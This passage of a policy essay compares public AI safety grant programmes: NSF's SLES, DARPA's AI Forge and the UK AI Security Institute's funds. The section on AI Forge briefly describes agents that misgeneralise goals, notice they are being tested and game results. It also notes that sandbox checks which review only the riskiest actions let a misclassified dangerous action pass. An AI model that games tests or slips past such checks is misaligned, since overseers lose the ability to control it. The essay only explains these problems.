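The non-profit Riverside Research runs the competition. Each university may submit one five-page abstract per cycle, and if it sends several, Riverside considers only the first that meets the rules. A governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners. DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, had told researchers to expect projects worth $750,000 to $3 million or more, but the organisers capped the first cycle at $1.5 million.

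Each project lasts 12 months, which is too short for most doctoral research. The funding cap is four times what the largest SLES grant could pay in a year, and the programme also supplies cloud computing and access to models.

The first cycle had closed by August, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, when the portal listed no active projects. By November the organisers had published a second set of challenges, which GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists under four headings instead of three. The new heading is AI assurance, or how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. The second set also adds the control of AI systems that carry out research and development on their own. The organisers had not named any winners on the portal, so there was not yet public evidence that AI Forge was paying for research.

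The official vocabulary had changed again by then. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NSF began replacing "AI" on its website. NSF spends over $700 million a year on the field, according to its page *Super Intelligence*. SLES, including the donors' money, had cost about 1.4% of that.

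### Safety for soldiers

DARPA justifies AI Forge on the grounds that its military challenges lack "immediate commercial payoff". Alur and colleagues made much the same economic argument for public funding of safety research.

SLES was mainly for civilian uses, whereas DARPA's starting point for AI Forge is the use of AI in war, where a system may act faster than people can supervise it. DARPA also wants to ensure "American AI dominance". Neither DARPA nor NSF used the word "safety" when announcing AI Forge, so it may not count as a dedicated AI safety call on a strict definition.

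Its content, however, is closer to alignment research than SLES's. DARPA names goal misgeneralization, which NSF had described without naming. DARPA also asks researchers to plan for agents whose learned goals differ from their operators' intentions, and warns that capable agents may notice they are being tested and game the results.

One of DARPA's challenges is to build a secure sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what an AI agent can do. Checking every action takes time. An agent sorting intelligence reports might take 10,000 actions an hour. If each check took two seconds, checking the actions one after another would take more than five and a half hours for every hour of work. If only the riskiest 1%, such as sending a file to another network, needed approval in advance, the checks would take just over three minutes. Software could review the other actions afterwards or sample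 them, but nobody would stop a dangerous action that the system had wrongly classed as routine.

DARPA wants containment "without degrading mission effectiveness". NSF asked SLES applicants to start from a safety guarantee, and a hospital robot that slows drastically when uncertain would be acceptable. A military commander might turn off a safeguard that slowed a system that much. DARPA's requirement therefore makes the problem harder in one respect, but it also pressures researchers to accept weaker protection.

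AI Forge's military purpose also limits who can take part. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects, and other foreign researchers need approval to join. Attacks, which NSF had left out of SLES, are one of the programme's main subjects.

Some people in the AI safety community welcomed the programme. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the programme's work a "crucial step" towards getting alignment research into government and military systems. Four years earlier, Murphy had to address worries about approaching national security officials. One post is not enough to show that opinion had changed, but this one was written to help DARPA find applicants despite the risks of approaching the military.

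NSF's involvement in both programmes does not make AI Forge a continuation of SLES. NSF's computing directorate ran SLES, while its technology directorate announced AI Forge, and DARPA traced AI Forge to the Action Plan and the 2026 workshop. The two programmes probably resemble each other because they drew on the same research field.

### AISI's new name and the Challenge Fund

When the British government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute in February 2025, Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Despite this narrower focus, AISI launched its largest grants programme five months later to fund research on loss of control.

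The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened its first new programme under its new name, the Challenge Fund, on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the name changed. According to the institute's *Grants* page, the fund offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project to universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world. The subjects include cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. AISI also invited other ideas on safety and security, as long as the research would not happen without its money.

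AISI considered applications as they arrived instead of setting a single deadline. It promised to assess a short first application within two to four weeks, allow about two weeks for a full one and decide within another four. A good proposal could therefore be approved in eight to ten weeks, and AISI was still recruiting applicants in June. This is close to a permanently open safety programme, which NSF never created. Successful applicants still have to wait for the money, however, because AISI normally pays monthly in arrears and only after they report on agreed milestones.

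There is less evidence that the systemic safety grants continued. AISI had kept £4.5 million for later phases, but its grants page doesn't mention any. The page says the first 20 projects are under way and applications are closed. It is unclear what happened to the remaining money.

The subject remained part of AISI's case for the Challenge Fund, which cited the danger of AI failures in finance, health care and energy. But the fund opened only a month after the systemic projects were due to start, so AISI chose its next programme before those projects could have suggested subjects for it.

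### The Alignment Project

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put this at $20 million, the same as the whole SLES budget, and noted that the White House's Action Plan had called for similar funding only a week before. The plan can hardly have prompted the British programme, because AISI already had partners including the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services.

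Researchers had six weeks to apply, according to *How to apply* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They could request between £50,000 and £1 million, plus computing power and advice from AISI staff. AISI received more than 800 applications from 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

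One grant went to LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, for an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control how AI systems behave, and whether making a system forget some of what it learns about its users would help. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable. These projects deal much more directly with advanced AI than most SLES awards did. Several American academics are doing this research with money from a British fund.

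Ministers announced the winners on 20 February 2026, the last day of an AI summit in India and 163 days after the deadline. NSF took 158 days to announce winners in the first SLES round, so a specialist institute was no faster here than a general science agency.

By then new partners, including OpenAI and Microsoft, had helped raise the total to £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI first described the £27 million as available and later as awarded. If the 60 projects received all of it, the average grant was £450,000.

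OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, or 21%, compared with Open Philanthropy's 25% share of SLES. But OpenAI sells the kind of system that the grantees are studying, and AISI tests OpenAI's models. AISI said that expert reviewers and a "moderation board" had judged the full proposals. It did not say what part, if any, the companies played in the selection.

In July 2025 the UK government justified its work on alignment with the argument Labour ministers had already used for the systemic grants. It said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", a lack of trust, and that the work would help preserve Britain's competitive edge.

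In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said that applications for the next round would open that summer. By August it had written on the fund's website, *The Alignment Project*, that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. If the first round used the full £27 million, there may have been no money left.

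### A partnership and an institute

| Programme | Opened or announced | Size | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES | February 2023 | $20 million | Archived after two rounds |
| AISI systemic safety grants | October 2024 | £4 million first phase, £8.5 million promised | 20 projects, no second phase announced |
| AISI Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Up to £200,000 per project | Recruiting applicants in June 2025 |
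| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | 60 projects, no second round expected in 2026 |
| AI Forge | June 2026 | Up to $1.5 million per project in the first cycle | First cycle closed, no winners listed by November 2026 |

SLES was a temporary agreement between NSF and its donors, and no organisation depended on its survival. When the money ran out, the officials who ran it could return to their other work. AISI had its own budget and had recruited more than 100 technical staff by 2026. When one grants programme ended, AISI's staff could design another, and they had good reason to, because outside research helped them do their own jobs.

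However, a permanent institute does not guarantee regular calls. Someone who missed the Alignment Project's deadline in September 2025 was in much the same position a year later as someone who had missed the last SLES deadline. Knowing that a funder will still exist is little help to a professor deciding whether to hire a student for four years if nobody knows what the funder will support.

Elections had a limited effect on the subject of the research. Labour kept the Conservatives' grants, and Trump's administration asked for research on interpretability and control soon after revoking Biden's order. In each country, officials justified the research in terms that suited their new political leaders. These justifications affected how the programmes operated. A British programme meant to build trust could accept foreign researchers and company money, while an American programme meant to strengthen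 the armed forces restricted who could lead its projects.

Two countries are not enough to show that governments should create institutes instead of temporary partnerships. Britain also had a prime minister who cared about the subject when AISI began, and the United States already had a large military research agency that could take over. SLES is a particularly poor test because its partners planned for it to end. A better test would be a temporary programme whose partners tried to renew it and failed, or a safety institute whose government lost interest.

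It is also unclear in both countries whether funding prompted by a surge of attention to AI can continue after that attention fades. The talks that led to SLES began before the surge, and public interest in AI was still high in 2026. Britain has promised to maintain AISI's funding until the end of the decade, but ministers have not yet had to defend that promise when few voters were thinking about AI.
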